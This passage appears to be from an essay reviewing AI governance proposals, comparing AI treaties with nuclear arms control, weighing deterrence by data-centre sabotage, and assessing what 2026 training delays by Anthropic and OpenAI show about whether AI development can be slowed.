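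Other objections are to the comparison with nuclear weapons that such treaties draw on. Hatz lists several from the research she reviews: AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do most of the work, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. She replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, since it shows which nuclear controls will not carry over to AI. The comparison holds fairly well for controlling chips but not for controlling ideas.

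Politics is a bigger obstacle than chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to accept their treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying instead on deterrence, which needs no signed agreement. Each power would refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. But each side would have to judge correctly how close the other was to superintelligence, and a mistake could start a war.

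### What the slowdowns count for

In 2026, Anthropic delayed training while it was ahead, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to sell. A strict fatalist would have predicted that no leading company would give up time voluntarily. A more careful fatalist can reply that the delays lasted weeks, that both companies kept releasing frontier models, and that neither ever intended to stop. But the end of a two-week pause doesn't show that AI is inevitable, because nobody was trying to prevent AI. Better evidence against inevitability would be a pause that all the leading companies joined, that outsiders could verify, and that lasted even though it cost the companies money.

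There is somewhat more evidence on tractability. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within days, as a player in a stag hunt should once another shows that it will hold back. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product, so this is weak evidence of how the companies would behave if the stakes were higher. The rules that companies cannot simply abandon, such as the AI Act and the limits on chip exports, come from governments that already controlled a market or a supply.

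The most encouraging part of the record may be that an attack that hurt nobody helped persuade the head of a leading AI company to ask for a slowdown in 2026, and later for laws to enforce it. The same person had seen little point in slowing down in 2023. Governments seriously debated international control of the atomic bomb only after it had destroyed two cities. On AI, they have not yet moved as far as the company head.
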